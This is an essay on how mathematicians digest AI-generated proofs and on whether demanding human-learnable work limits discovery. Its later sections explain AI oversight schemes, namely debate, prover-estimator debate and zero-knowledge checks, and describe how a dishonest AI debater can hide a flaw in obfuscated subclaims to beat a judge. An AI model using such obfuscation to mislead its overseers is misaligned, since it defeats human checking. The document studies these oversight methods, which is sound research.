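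The readable proof takes up six sections and an appendix of OpenAI's paper. Its main new idea is an extra differential equation built from a *quaternionic Hessian*. A Hessian is a table of a function's second derivatives, and this one uses quaternions, which are numbers with four components. An equation involving the table's determinant leads to the annular estimate, an inequality that the rest of the proof depends on. The note describes the three parts of that argument informally before giving the details.

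The note appeared in November, so specialists took at most five weeks from the proof's publication to explain it to their colleagues. That is quick for a problem that had been open for 35 years, but it is only one sign of understanding. New theorems that mathematicians prove with the idea would be better evidence that they have learned it, and those take longer.

### The cost of a Fourier transform

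A Fourier transform turns a list of $N$ numbers into another list of $N$ numbers, each a weighted sum of all the originals. It can split a sound into its pitches, for example. Computing each sum separately takes about $N^2$ operations. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, reuses partial sums and needs only about $N\log N$. For a list of four numbers, it reduces the number of additions from 12 to 8.

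In the standard theoretical model, a *linear circuit*, each operation forms a weighted sum of two values that are already available. OpenAI's 41-page paper of 24 November 2026 proves that the minimum number of operations is about $N\sqrt{\log N}$. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that at least a constant times $N\sqrt{\log N}$ operations are necessary, and that $N(\log N)^{1/2+\varepsilon}$ are enough for any $\varepsilon>0$. The old count is larger than the new one by a factor of $\sqrt{\log N}$, which is only about 4.5 for a list of a million numbers, and unknown constants could cancel even that saving. The result has little practical use because real programs spend most of their time moving data, which the model ignores.

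The faster method starts from the Walsh–Hadamard transform, a simpler relative whose weights are all $+1$ or $-1$. With $N=2^m$ inputs, each weight is a product of $m=\log_2 N$ signs. Coin tosses illustrate where the square root comes from. The product of 100 signs depends only on whether the number of minus signs is odd or even, and a polynomial needs degree 100 to give the right product for every count from 0 to 100. But if the signs behave like fair coin tosses, the count falls between 40 and 60 about 96 per cent of the time, and a polynomial of degree 20 can be correct for all 21 of those counts. The usual spread grows with $\sqrt m$, and so does the degree. OpenAI's construction processes many inputs together, so that a polynomial of roughly this degree gives the exact value at almost every position. It then corrects the few exceptions, whose positions are set in advance.

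The proof that no circuit can do much better may matter more to theorists. Nobody had been able to prove, for unrestricted circuits, that any explicit transformation of this kind needs more than a constant times $N$ operations, a problem that goes back to Leslie Valiant's work in the 1970s. The proof assigns each table of weights a number that combines its rank (roughly, how many of its rows are independent) with how many nonzero entries it has. Any very small circuit for the Fourier transform would yield a table of low rank plus one with few nonzero entries, and the proof uses these numbers to rule that out. OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication uses the same framework.

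Within a day, a blogger writing as Ikesan had rebuilt the formal proof in about four hours on an ordinary Apple computer, and found no gaps or added axioms. As a test, Ikesan changed the exponent in the statement to 1/3, and the check correctly rejected it. The part that a person has to read is short, since it defines only the operations, the Fourier table and the meaning of cost. Maier compared this part with the paper and found that it matched.

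Maier's article came out a week after the paper and describes the main ideas in plain language, but by then no specialist had published a review of the mathematics. Explanations of related results have also been slow to appear. On 6 October OpenAI released a method for multiplying whole numbers in slightly fewer than $n\log n$ steps. Two months later, Vitalik (2026) worked through it for outsiders in *What AI math is like*, and notes that by then the method was no longer the best.

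### Results at different stages of digestion

In recent work on fluid equations, by comparison, mathematicians who used AI to find proofs worked on the explanation themselves. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Euler equations do the same for fluids without viscosity. Mathematicians wanted to know whether either can "blow up", meaning produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. In September, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI heavily to prove blowup for several fluid equations with a smooth outside force. Tao (2026) wrote on 8 September that the pair had spent weeks reworking the arguments into an acceptable form, and that Buckmaster had explained some of the key ideas by phone.

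Those ideas are simple to outline. The proof repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying ripples to an existing flow. The slower parts of the flow amplify the ripples exponentially until they dominate, just as the next ripples are added. Tao already knew the approach, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, so there was less to explain.

In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster removed the outside force from both equations, working with Matei Coiculescu on Euler. Alpöge also used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists the three results in order of how "digested" they were. The table lists them with OpenAI's two results.

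| Result | Formal proof | Readable version | Human understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing | Lean, one day after discovery | Six sections and an appendix, written by the model | Specialists' account within five weeks |
| Fourier transform | Lean, released with the paper | 41 pages | No specialist review after one week |
| Euler blowup, no outside force | Lean | Paper that people can read | Most digested of Tao's three |
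| Navier–Stokes blowup, no outside force | Lean | Technically readable, but needs proper rewriting | General strategy broadly clear |
| Generalized Riemann Hypothesis | Lean, enormous | None at first | People still extracting the strategy |

All five have formal proofs, so the amount of checking doesn't explain the differences in the last column. The Navier–Stokes proof follows a route experts had expected. It starts with an approximate solution found by computer, then shows that an exact one lies nearby. Anyone in the field could see the plan before following the details. For the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, people had only the code, which seems to draw on large parts of modern number theory. Tao expected mathematicians to need some time to digest the proof, but noted that they could at least ask Alpöge for help.

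### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers had a version of this argument almost fifty years earlier, after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of more than a thousand patterns, and they used a computer for about 1,200 hours to check that none of those patterns could occur in it.

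Thomas Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. On the traditional view, a proof is convincing, has a formal counterpart and is *surveyable*, meaning a mathematician can check it from beginning to end. Nobody could survey the computer's part, so Tymoczko held that belief in the theorem rested partly on something like an experiment. He thought appealing to a computer was much like appealing to Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician so gifted that his colleagues began to accept a theorem simply because "Simon says" it is true.

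Paul Teller (1980), in *Computer Proof*, replied that surveying is how people find out whether they have a proof, not part of what makes something a proof, so a computer only gives them a new way to find out. In the same year, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that people also rely on experience when they trust long hand calculations, having found that careful people usually get them right. These replies are strong on the question of truth, and they became stronger in 2005, when Georges Gonthier formalised the whole four-colour proof in Coq, an older system similar to Lean. For that theorem, people then had to trust only one small general checker instead of special-purpose programs.

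Simon more closely resembles an AI system that announces theorems without formal proofs. If Simon supplied a formal proof, nobody would need to rely on Simon's record, because anyone could run the checker. Checking the proof also meets Duede's condition that scientists justify an opaque system's output independently of how the system found it.

But surveying a proof also taught mathematicians why the theorem was true, and formal checking does not replace that. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston argued that the controversy over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its truth and reflected a desire to understand the proof. In 1996 Neil Robertson and three colleagues reduced the proof's list of patterns to 633, which was still too many to check by hand.

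### Whether an unexplained proof is progress

The same disagreement returned on a much larger scale on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in 719 manuscripts. Lean proofs covered the main results of about 42 per cent of the manuscripts. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 63 per cent of the problems as fully solved. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech et al. consider this normal for research at this level, but point out that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

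In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) called it one of the biggest days in mathematical history, although almost nobody had understood any of the proofs. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, it is hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than known methods do. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for many years. When she first tried to read OpenAI's proof, she found it so badly written that she could not follow it without the AI model Astra, which pieced together basic claims scattered through the paper. The proof relies on a recursive code that she described as "alien craziness", and she suspects that a proof using a more natural code may exist.

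If Moshkovitz is right, much of the difficulty comes from how the model searched and wrote, and a better method could remove it. Bad exposition is easier to fix, because a person or another model can rewrite a paper, much as a translator model rewrote school-maths solutions. In mathematics the rewriter could also check the new version in Lean, which would catch missing steps. If the argument itself is strange, somebody has to find a different proof.

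How much an unexplained proof is worth depends partly on the problem. Researchers had already shown that many approximation problems are hard if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, so its proof settles those questions at once, even for people who never read it. OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic kind of logic problem takes exponentially long to solve, is also useful without an explanation, because it removes the support for results that assumed the hypothesis. Yang reports that hundreds of papers had built on it.

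Navier–Stokes is different, as Tao (2026) argued on 3 September, before the first proofs appeared. Engineers already simulate fluids well and know the limits of their methods, so a yes-or-no answer would hardly change weather forecasting. Tao had expected AI to help solve the problem and make further advances easier, but he worried that a largely AI-generated solution might instead spoil the problem as a source of new ideas. The September and November proofs partly ease this worry because their human authors could explain the strategy, but it still applies to any proof that exists only as code.

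Aaronson takes a middle position. He is confident that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the 372 results could do many new things with them, some practical. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to let AI do the understanding and applying too. But he rejects the view that companies should leave open problems alone. When a group called the Association for Human Mathematics objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," he replied that anyone may try to solve an open problem, and that holding back would serve mathematicians' careers more than the public.

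In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is close to being "solved", as people say chess and Go have been. The comparison is a little reassuring because professional Go players did improve, though mostly once they could use a program to analyze any position. A mathematician reading a finished proof is more like a player studying AlphaGo's published games, although an AI system could help by answering questions about the proof.

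In 2016 Henry Yuen proved that the chance of winning many copies of a certain kind of quantum game at once falls at least at a polynomial rate, but left open whether it falls exponentially. OpenAI's model proved that it does. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes the proof is correct, partly because it comes with a Lean formalisation, but expects to need time to digest it. The proof starts where Yuen's paper stopped and adds techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably know between them. Yuen found OpenAI's document about the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque". Yuen could still relate the proof to familiar work, which Moshkovitz found much harder to do with hers.

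### Paying for the explanation

Critics thought OpenAI had left too much of the explaining to others. In late September, a group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study had recommended, among other things, that AI companies stop testing their private models on advanced mathematical problems and formalise any proof that people did not understand. Sizov (2026), in *OpenAI's Mathematical Solutions Do Not Meet the Field's Standards*, reports that the October release fell short on both points. Only ten of the manuscripts came with material on how the model had reached its result. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that the company had disclosed neither the procedure nor the failure rate. OpenAI had promised better citations and exposition in future in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published with the release.

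OpenAI changed its approach later that month. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the model's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to act as "shepherds" who organise groups to understand the new results. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the shepherds are Ryan Williams of MIT, and Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis with Francis Zane. Their job is to verify, study and explain the disproof, even though Lean has already accepted it.

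A rough calculation suggests that this second job costs a similar amount to the search. Leech and colleagues estimate that each October result took between $100 and $1,000 of computing. The model tried about 4,000 problems, so if failures cost as much as successes, the whole search cost between $400,000 and $4 million. If one specialist needs four weeks to digest each of the 372 results, that comes to about 30 years of expert work, or some $3 million at $100,000 a year. More computers can speed up a search, but for many of these papers only a handful of people have the background to read them. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), summarising reactions from more than three dozen mathematicians, reports that making sense of the release will take years.

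These systems had to satisfy only a checker, not write proofs that people could follow, so the theorems show no loss of performance from requiring legibility. Experts instead had to spend time afterwards understanding the proofs. Specialists had an account of local smoothing within five weeks, an outsider's explanation of the multiplication method took two months, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis initially had no readable proof. Formal checking has become much faster, with the work on Fermat's Last Theorem falling from 11 days to 30 hours in about two months. AI can help people navigate a badly written paper, as it did for Moshkovitz, but nobody has yet measured whether it shortens the time they need to understand one.

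## Whether the requirement limits discovery for good

A theorem that a computer has checked can wait for its explanation. Mathematicians may take years to understand the proof, but they can use the theorem in the meantime. A more serious worry is that a demand for work people can learn from would keep some discoveries out of reach for good. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

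1. People can learn only a limited amount.
2. Some valuable discoveries go beyond that limit, or depend on steps that do.
3. A system that has to produce learnable work discards such steps.
4. Therefore the system never makes those discoveries.

The requirement would prevent a discovery forever only if people could not learn a certain step now or in the future, the system had no way around that step, and nobody returned to it later.

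### How much people can hold

Hughes and colleagues imagine a person reading Wikipedia articles in order of increasing difficulty. Every so often an article is harder to predict than any before it, but the earlier articles help with the later ones because human knowledge is interlinked. The series is open-ended for this reader until their memory fills up and they start to forget. Someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with an article on the chain rule, however much they have read. The series is then no longer learnable for them, because learnability requires that a longer history makes the next article easier to predict.

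The breadth of the subject also affects how long a series stays novel. Someone who read only about elliptic curve cryptography would understand every article before running out of memory, and the series would then stop being novel. Similarly, some systems run out of novelty before their observers run out of memory. AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world, starts to plateau after about a month of training because its neural network and its range of tasks are too limited.

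People can hold far more knowledge together than any one of them can alone. Hughes and colleagues point out that human technology stays open-ended only because people can compress their knowledge into a form that fits in their collective memory. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) proposes a similar idea, "durable collective human understanding", which a community spreads across its members and maintains by teaching newcomers. Suppose each of 1,000 specialists can remember 100 results, and five people must know a result for it to survive retirements and career changes. Together the specialists can keep 20,000 results, 200 times as many as any one of them. That total is still finite, and maintaining it takes constant teaching.

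Compression can raise the total without adding people. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, describe how a new concept does this. One of their examples is "number", a single idea that applies equally to five apples, seven chairs and three people. Let $F$ be a family of tasks and $L_{\mathcal L}(\pi)$ the length of a definition of the concept $\pi$ in the existing language $\mathcal L$. Let $L^B_{\mathcal L}(f)$ be the length of the shortest solution to task $f$ that a search with budget $B$ can find, which counts as infinite if the search finds none. Adding $\pi$ to the language gives $\mathcal L'$. Cao and Yang call the concept *generative* if it meets two conditions. The first is *amortized compression*,

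$$L_{\mathcal L}(\pi)+\sum_{f\in F}L^B_{\mathcal L'}(f)\;<\;\sum_{f\in F}L^B_{\mathcal L}(f),$$

which means that the concept saves more across the family than it costs to define. The second is *feasibility extension*: for some of the tasks, $L^B_{\mathcal L}(f)=\infty$ but $L^B_{\mathcal L'}(f)<\infty$, so the search can now solve tasks that it could not solve before.

In a made-up example, three tasks have solutions of 30, 40 and 50 symbols, and a fourth needs 200, which is too long for the search to find. A new concept takes 25 symbols to define and shortens the four solutions to 15, 20, 25 and 60. The first three solutions now take 85 symbols in all, including the definition, instead of 120, and the fourth is short enough for the search to find.

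Taken literally, the second condition makes the first almost trivial. If even one task was out of reach before, the right-hand side of the inequality is infinite, so any concept that brings the whole family within reach satisfies it, however long its definition. The first condition limits the length of the definition only if the sums leave out tasks that had no solution before, as they did in the example.

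The second condition weakens the argument for a permanent limit. A discovery may be beyond people only until somebody introduces the missing concept. Negative numbers, for instance, gave meaning to algebraic steps that had seemed impossible. Machines can also create concepts in narrow settings. DreamCoder, a system that learns to write programs, turns fragments that recur in its solutions into library functions and reuses them on later tasks. But a concept that shortens descriptions for a machine might not shorten them for a person, because the two start from different languages.

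Not everything can be compressed, because there are fewer short descriptions than long strings. In any binary code, fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a description more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself. Useful discoveries are not random strings, so this is weak evidence of how many of them resist compression. Individual cases are also hard to settle because, as Cao and Yang note, the length of the shortest possible description is incomputable. An artifact that seems impossible to shorten may have a short description that nobody has found.

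The first premise is therefore true of people at any given time. But the limit is on the quantity of descriptions they can hold, and new concepts let the same quantity cover more.

### Discoveries that nobody could learn

The second premise is that some valuable discoveries stay beyond human understanding even so. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) raises the possibility that AI systems will produce theories that predict experiments extremely well but that no human mind can truly comprehend. It compares this to chess engines, whose play does not map onto human players' concepts. But grandmasters did learn some of AlphaZero's ideas from examples, which makes the comparison less worrying. Hughes and colleagues also mention a search for weaknesses in Go programs built on AlphaZero's design. It found ways to beat them that even amateurs can learn, so very strong programs had missed something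 well within human reach.

Mathematics offers firmer support for a permanent limit. A method of Kurt Gödel's lets one write a statement in formal arithmetic that amounts to "this statement has no proof shorter than $10^{100}$ symbols". If it had a shorter proof, the system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, the statement is true, and any proof of it has at least $10^{100}$ symbols, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A proof does exist, because a computer with enough time could check every shorter candidate and confirm that none works.

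So some discoveries are certainly too long for people who may use only a fixed set of methods. But the previous paragraph explained in a few lines why the statement is true, by assuming that the system proves only truths, which the system cannot prove about itself. This extra assumption served the same purpose as a new concept. The statement is also of no use to anyone, and nobody has shown that a valuable discovery is beyond people whatever concepts they invent.

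If people could never understand a discovery, what they would lose by rejecting it depends on what makes it valuable. A drug that works helps patients whether or not anybody understands it. A theory is different if, as *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* argues, science aims at understanding as well as reliable knowledge. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) takes a similar view and describes the challenge of putting machine discoveries into a vocabulary that human scientists can recognise and value. If people rejected a theory that no one could ever learn, they would lose its predictions and whatever they could build with them, but they would lose no understanding, because they could never have understood it.

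### Checking more than one could work out

People can also benefit from a discovery they can't learn if they can check it, and they can check a surprising amount by asking questions. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to him. A friend tells him they are different colours. He hides the balls behind his back, shows one, hides it again, then shows one of the two at random and asks whether he switched. The friend can see the colours, so he always knows. If the balls were the same colour, he would have to guess, and would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of getting 20 answers in a row right. After 20 right answers, the man can be almost certain that the balls differ, but he still can't tell which one is red.

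In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. A verifier who can only read a written solution can settle problems in the class NP, those whose answers are quick to check. In 1992 Adi Shamir showed that a verifier who can ask random questions can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

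*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. If both sides play perfectly, debate can settle any question in PSPACE. One of the paper's examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and gives 41,538 for the lower half, which is right, and 36,962 for the upper half. Bob, who can count primes himself, points to the upper half as wrong. Alice then has to divide that half in two, and so on. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has to do only some addition and that one test, and doesn't need to be able to count primes.

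*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little of a debate the judge has to read. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation. Bob either accepts the computation or points to one step that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits for a computation of $s$ steps, plus three bits for Alice's result at that step and its two inputs. For a computation of about a billion steps, the judge reads 33 bits.

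A judge can catch a lie by reading 33 bits but can't learn much from them. If an observer's loss measures surprise in bits, reading 33 bits can reduce the expected loss on a later artifact by at most 33 bits, even if the observer reasons perfectly. A proof that would have surprised the observer by a million bits remains almost as surprising. The judge can read more of Alice's billion results, but that takes the time the protocol was meant to save.

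Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a more everyday example. One AI system writes a large change to a piece of software, and another reviews it. The two systems argue about whether one function returns the right value, then about one step inside it, then about how a library behaves. In the end, a human judge only has to find out which version of the library is running. The judge can reward the right system without having read the code, and will be no better prepared to judge the next change.

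In cryptography, a *zero-knowledge* proof lets a verifier check a claim while learning nothing except that it is correct. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that this is not possible in general for computations that rely on outside answers, such as a doctor's judgement or a laboratory test. For example, a company might want to show that its secret drug molecule passes certain tests, but a partner who wants to repeat a test has to submit the molecule's structure. Zero knowledge becomes possible again if the laboratory signs its results cryptographically, because the partner can then trust them without repeating the tests. "Learning" here means obtaining any information that the verifier could not have computed alone, which requires much less than understanding, so a partner might learn the molecule's structure without knowing why the drug works.

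### Where checking stops

These methods also have limits. Irving and colleagues base debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say only experiments can show where this is true. The claim fails when a dishonest debater splits an easy question into very hard subclaims, because the opponent may know that one of them is wrong without being able to find it. This *obfuscated arguments* problem arose spontaneously in experiments with debate.

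Prover-estimator debate is a way to avoid the problem. Alice still splits the question into subclaims, but Bob only has to give each one a probability. To make progress, Alice has to pick a probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither of them can find the flaw in Alice's argument, Alice can't identify a probability that is wrong, and she loses.

The drawback is that the protocol rejects some correct arguments. Alice has to split the question so that tiny changes to the probabilities of the subclaims do not change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition *stability*. (Their first version defined it wrongly, and three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the mistake.) If every efficient way of splitting the question is unstable, the protocol rejects even a true claim, because it can't distinguish that claim from a false one. But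 Alice needs only one stable way.

Human judgement causes a further difficulty, because classic interactive proofs need a task with exact rules and a lot of useful work has none. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives methods that need only one prover when a computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same if a small share of the outside answers it relies on are wrong. Suppose the verdict on a long contract rests on 10,000 human judgements and would survive errors in 1 per cent of them. To change the verdict, a dishonest system has to falsify more than 100 judgements, and a random sample of 300 would catch at least one of these more than 95 per cent of the time. The full method also has to confirm that the system asked the right questions. Chen and colleagues point out that if the verdict depends on every judgement, the checker has to verify them all.

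A formal proof also depends on every step, but each step follows exact rules, so Lean can check millions of them. The hardest discoveries to check are therefore long arguments that rest on many fallible judgements, all of which have to be right. Scientists have good reason to distrust such arguments, whoever makes them. So requiring only that people can check a system's work excludes few discoveries that anyone should have accepted. If people have to be able to learn from the work, checking it does not help, and the third premise matters more.

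### What the rule applies to

The third premise assumes that the system throws away any step that nobody can learn. Whether it does depends on what the rule covers.

| The rule applies to | What happens to an unlearnable step | What happens to a discovery that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | The system discards it | Lost, unless there is another route |
| Whatever the system builds on | The system stores it until people learn it | Delayed, and lost only if they never do |
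| Final products | The system uses it freely | Made, if the discovery itself is learnable |
| Whatever people put to use | The system uses it freely | Made, but left unused until people learn it |

In *Position*, an updated version of their paper on the safety of open-ended agents, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) suggest safety measures that correspond to three of these rows: screening all of a system's outputs, filtering which artifacts pass on to later rounds, and limiting what the system can do in the real world.

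The argument for a permanent limit is strongest if the requirement applies to every step. POET's walkers needed skills they could only learn on other terrains, and a rule that removed those terrains would have removed the skills too. It is also hard to tell which steps matter. Cao and Yang argue that the value of a new concept may not be clear until people have used it on problems they could not state before. Nobody could have measured the value of "entropy" or "gene" by the standards in use when each idea first appeared. They suggest that open-ended systems should keep apparently useless concepts long enough for a use to emerge.

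The same reasoning applies to learnability, because a step that baffles everyone now may make sense after later work supplies the right concept. Storing the step takes very little effort compared with finding it again. Archiving unlearnable steps is therefore better than deleting them, even for someone who wants strict limits, because it gives people just as much control over what the system builds on.

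If the rule covers only final products, the system can reason however it likes and then explain the result, as when one model solves a problem and another translates the solution. Far fewer discoveries are at risk, because only the last step has to be learnable. But people then see the least of the process while it is under way, which is when Sheth and colleagues want to catch a search that is heading somewhere dangerous.

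If the rule covers only what people put to use, it does not restrict the search. A strange new drug might sit in a database for years until researchers understood it well enough to approve a trial. That delay would harm patients, but the discovery would still be in the database.

### An illustration of a limit on pace

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system could produce 100 results a year, people can learn 10 a year, and the system may build only on results that people have learned. The system would reach its thousandth result after 100 years, compared with 10 without this rule. The delay grows with each result, but the rule excludes none of them. If people got 5 per cent better at learning each year, the thousandth result would arrive after about 37 years.

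The delay could be shorter still, because people would choose which 10 results to learn. If a few results make most of the later work possible, learning those first would barely slow the system. But someone who needs a treatment now would not benefit from one that arrives 90 years late.

The calculation also assumes that people keep what they have learned. Suppose instead that they have to relearn each result every 40 years, as experts retire and students replace them. Once people know $S$ results, keeping them up uses $S/40$ of their yearly capacity and leaves

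$$10-\frac{S}{40}$$

for new ones. At 400 results, nothing is left over, and the thousandth result never arrives. The same rule now sets a limit on reach, for the same reason that the Wikipedia reader eventually stops making progress.

Compression can raise this limit. If better concepts cut the effort of learning each result to a third from the start, people could learn 30 results a year and maintain up to 1,200, reaching the thousandth after about 72 years. Whether a rule like this delays discoveries or prevents them therefore depends on whether concepts improve fast enough to make room for new results.

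### An illustration with several routes

The second illustration, also invented, concerns a rule that applies to every step. Suppose a discovery needs 10 steps, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being unlearnable. A single route survives only if all 10 steps are learnable, which has a probability of

$$0.8^{10}\approx 0.11.$$

With 20 independent routes to the same discovery, the chance that at least one survives is

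$$1-(1-0.8^{10})^{20}\approx 0.90.$$

A rule that blocks almost nine routes in ten would therefore usually leave the discovery possible. If the rule covered only the final product, even a single route would be enough 80 per cent of the time.

The result depends heavily on two of the assumptions. One is that the routes are independent. If all 20 routes shared five of their 10 steps, the chance would fall to about 33 per cent, because one unlearnable step among those five would block every route. Real routes probably do share steps. For example, the evolved bin-packing rules from two separate systems rely on the same idea.

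The calculation also assumes 10 steps. With 30, a single route has about a 1 in 800 chance of surviving, and 20 independent routes give only a 2 per cent chance that at least one survives. Getting back to 90 per cent would take about 1,860 routes. An every-step rule is therefore most damaging to discoveries at the end of long chains, which open-ended systems are supposed to build.

The 20 per cent chance that a step is blocked could also fall over time. If people learned enough to halve it, a single 10-step route would survive 35 per cent of the time instead of 11. A system that kept its old steps could then try the blocked routes again.

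No one has estimated any of these quantities for a real system. Researchers could start with the recorded history of an evolutionary search. They could ask people which intermediate programs they can learn from, then count how many of the best final programs have a line of descent made up only of those programs.

### Safety, speed and novelty

Sheth and colleagues propose an *artifact complexity budget*, which limits how much each new artifact can differ from the last, or how fast artifacts can change, so that people have a chance to keep up. This mainly slows discovery, because a system can still go a long way in small steps. It rules out a discovery for good only if no series of small steps can reach it. A cap on an artifact's total complexity would be much stricter, because it would permanently rule out everything above the cap.

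Sheth and colleagues see such choices as part of an "Impossible Triangle" of safety, speed (the rate at which a system produces artifacts) and novelty (how original the artifacts are). They claim that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, an AI agent that reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch. Its public collection of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it.

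This example shows that one fast-growing system was insecure, but without a comparison to a system that grew as quickly under stricter checks, it does not show that the insecurity was unavoidable. The triangle may also apply only to systems that already do as well as possible. A badly designed system could improve on all three at once, much as training a separate translator produced checkable maths solutions without lowering accuracy. Where a trade-off does exist, slower production delays discoveries, while a lasting limit on novelty can rule some out.

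Sheth and colleagues also consider the objection that limits on open-ended systems may be so restrictive that they destroy the systems' benefits. They reply that they don't want to constrain development broadly, and that finding risks early protects the benefits by avoiding harmful failures and hasty regulation afterwards. This is in some tension with the paper's position that the risks must be addressed "before further development". They also don't say how much discovery a given limit would prevent.

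Their advice on applications is more persuasive. They would allow freer exploration in art and games, where failures do little harm, and slower, more cautious exploration in areas such as drug discovery. A laboratory could follow the same principle within a single project by letting the system explore freely in simulation, keeping everything it finds, and requiring that people understand a design before anyone builds it.
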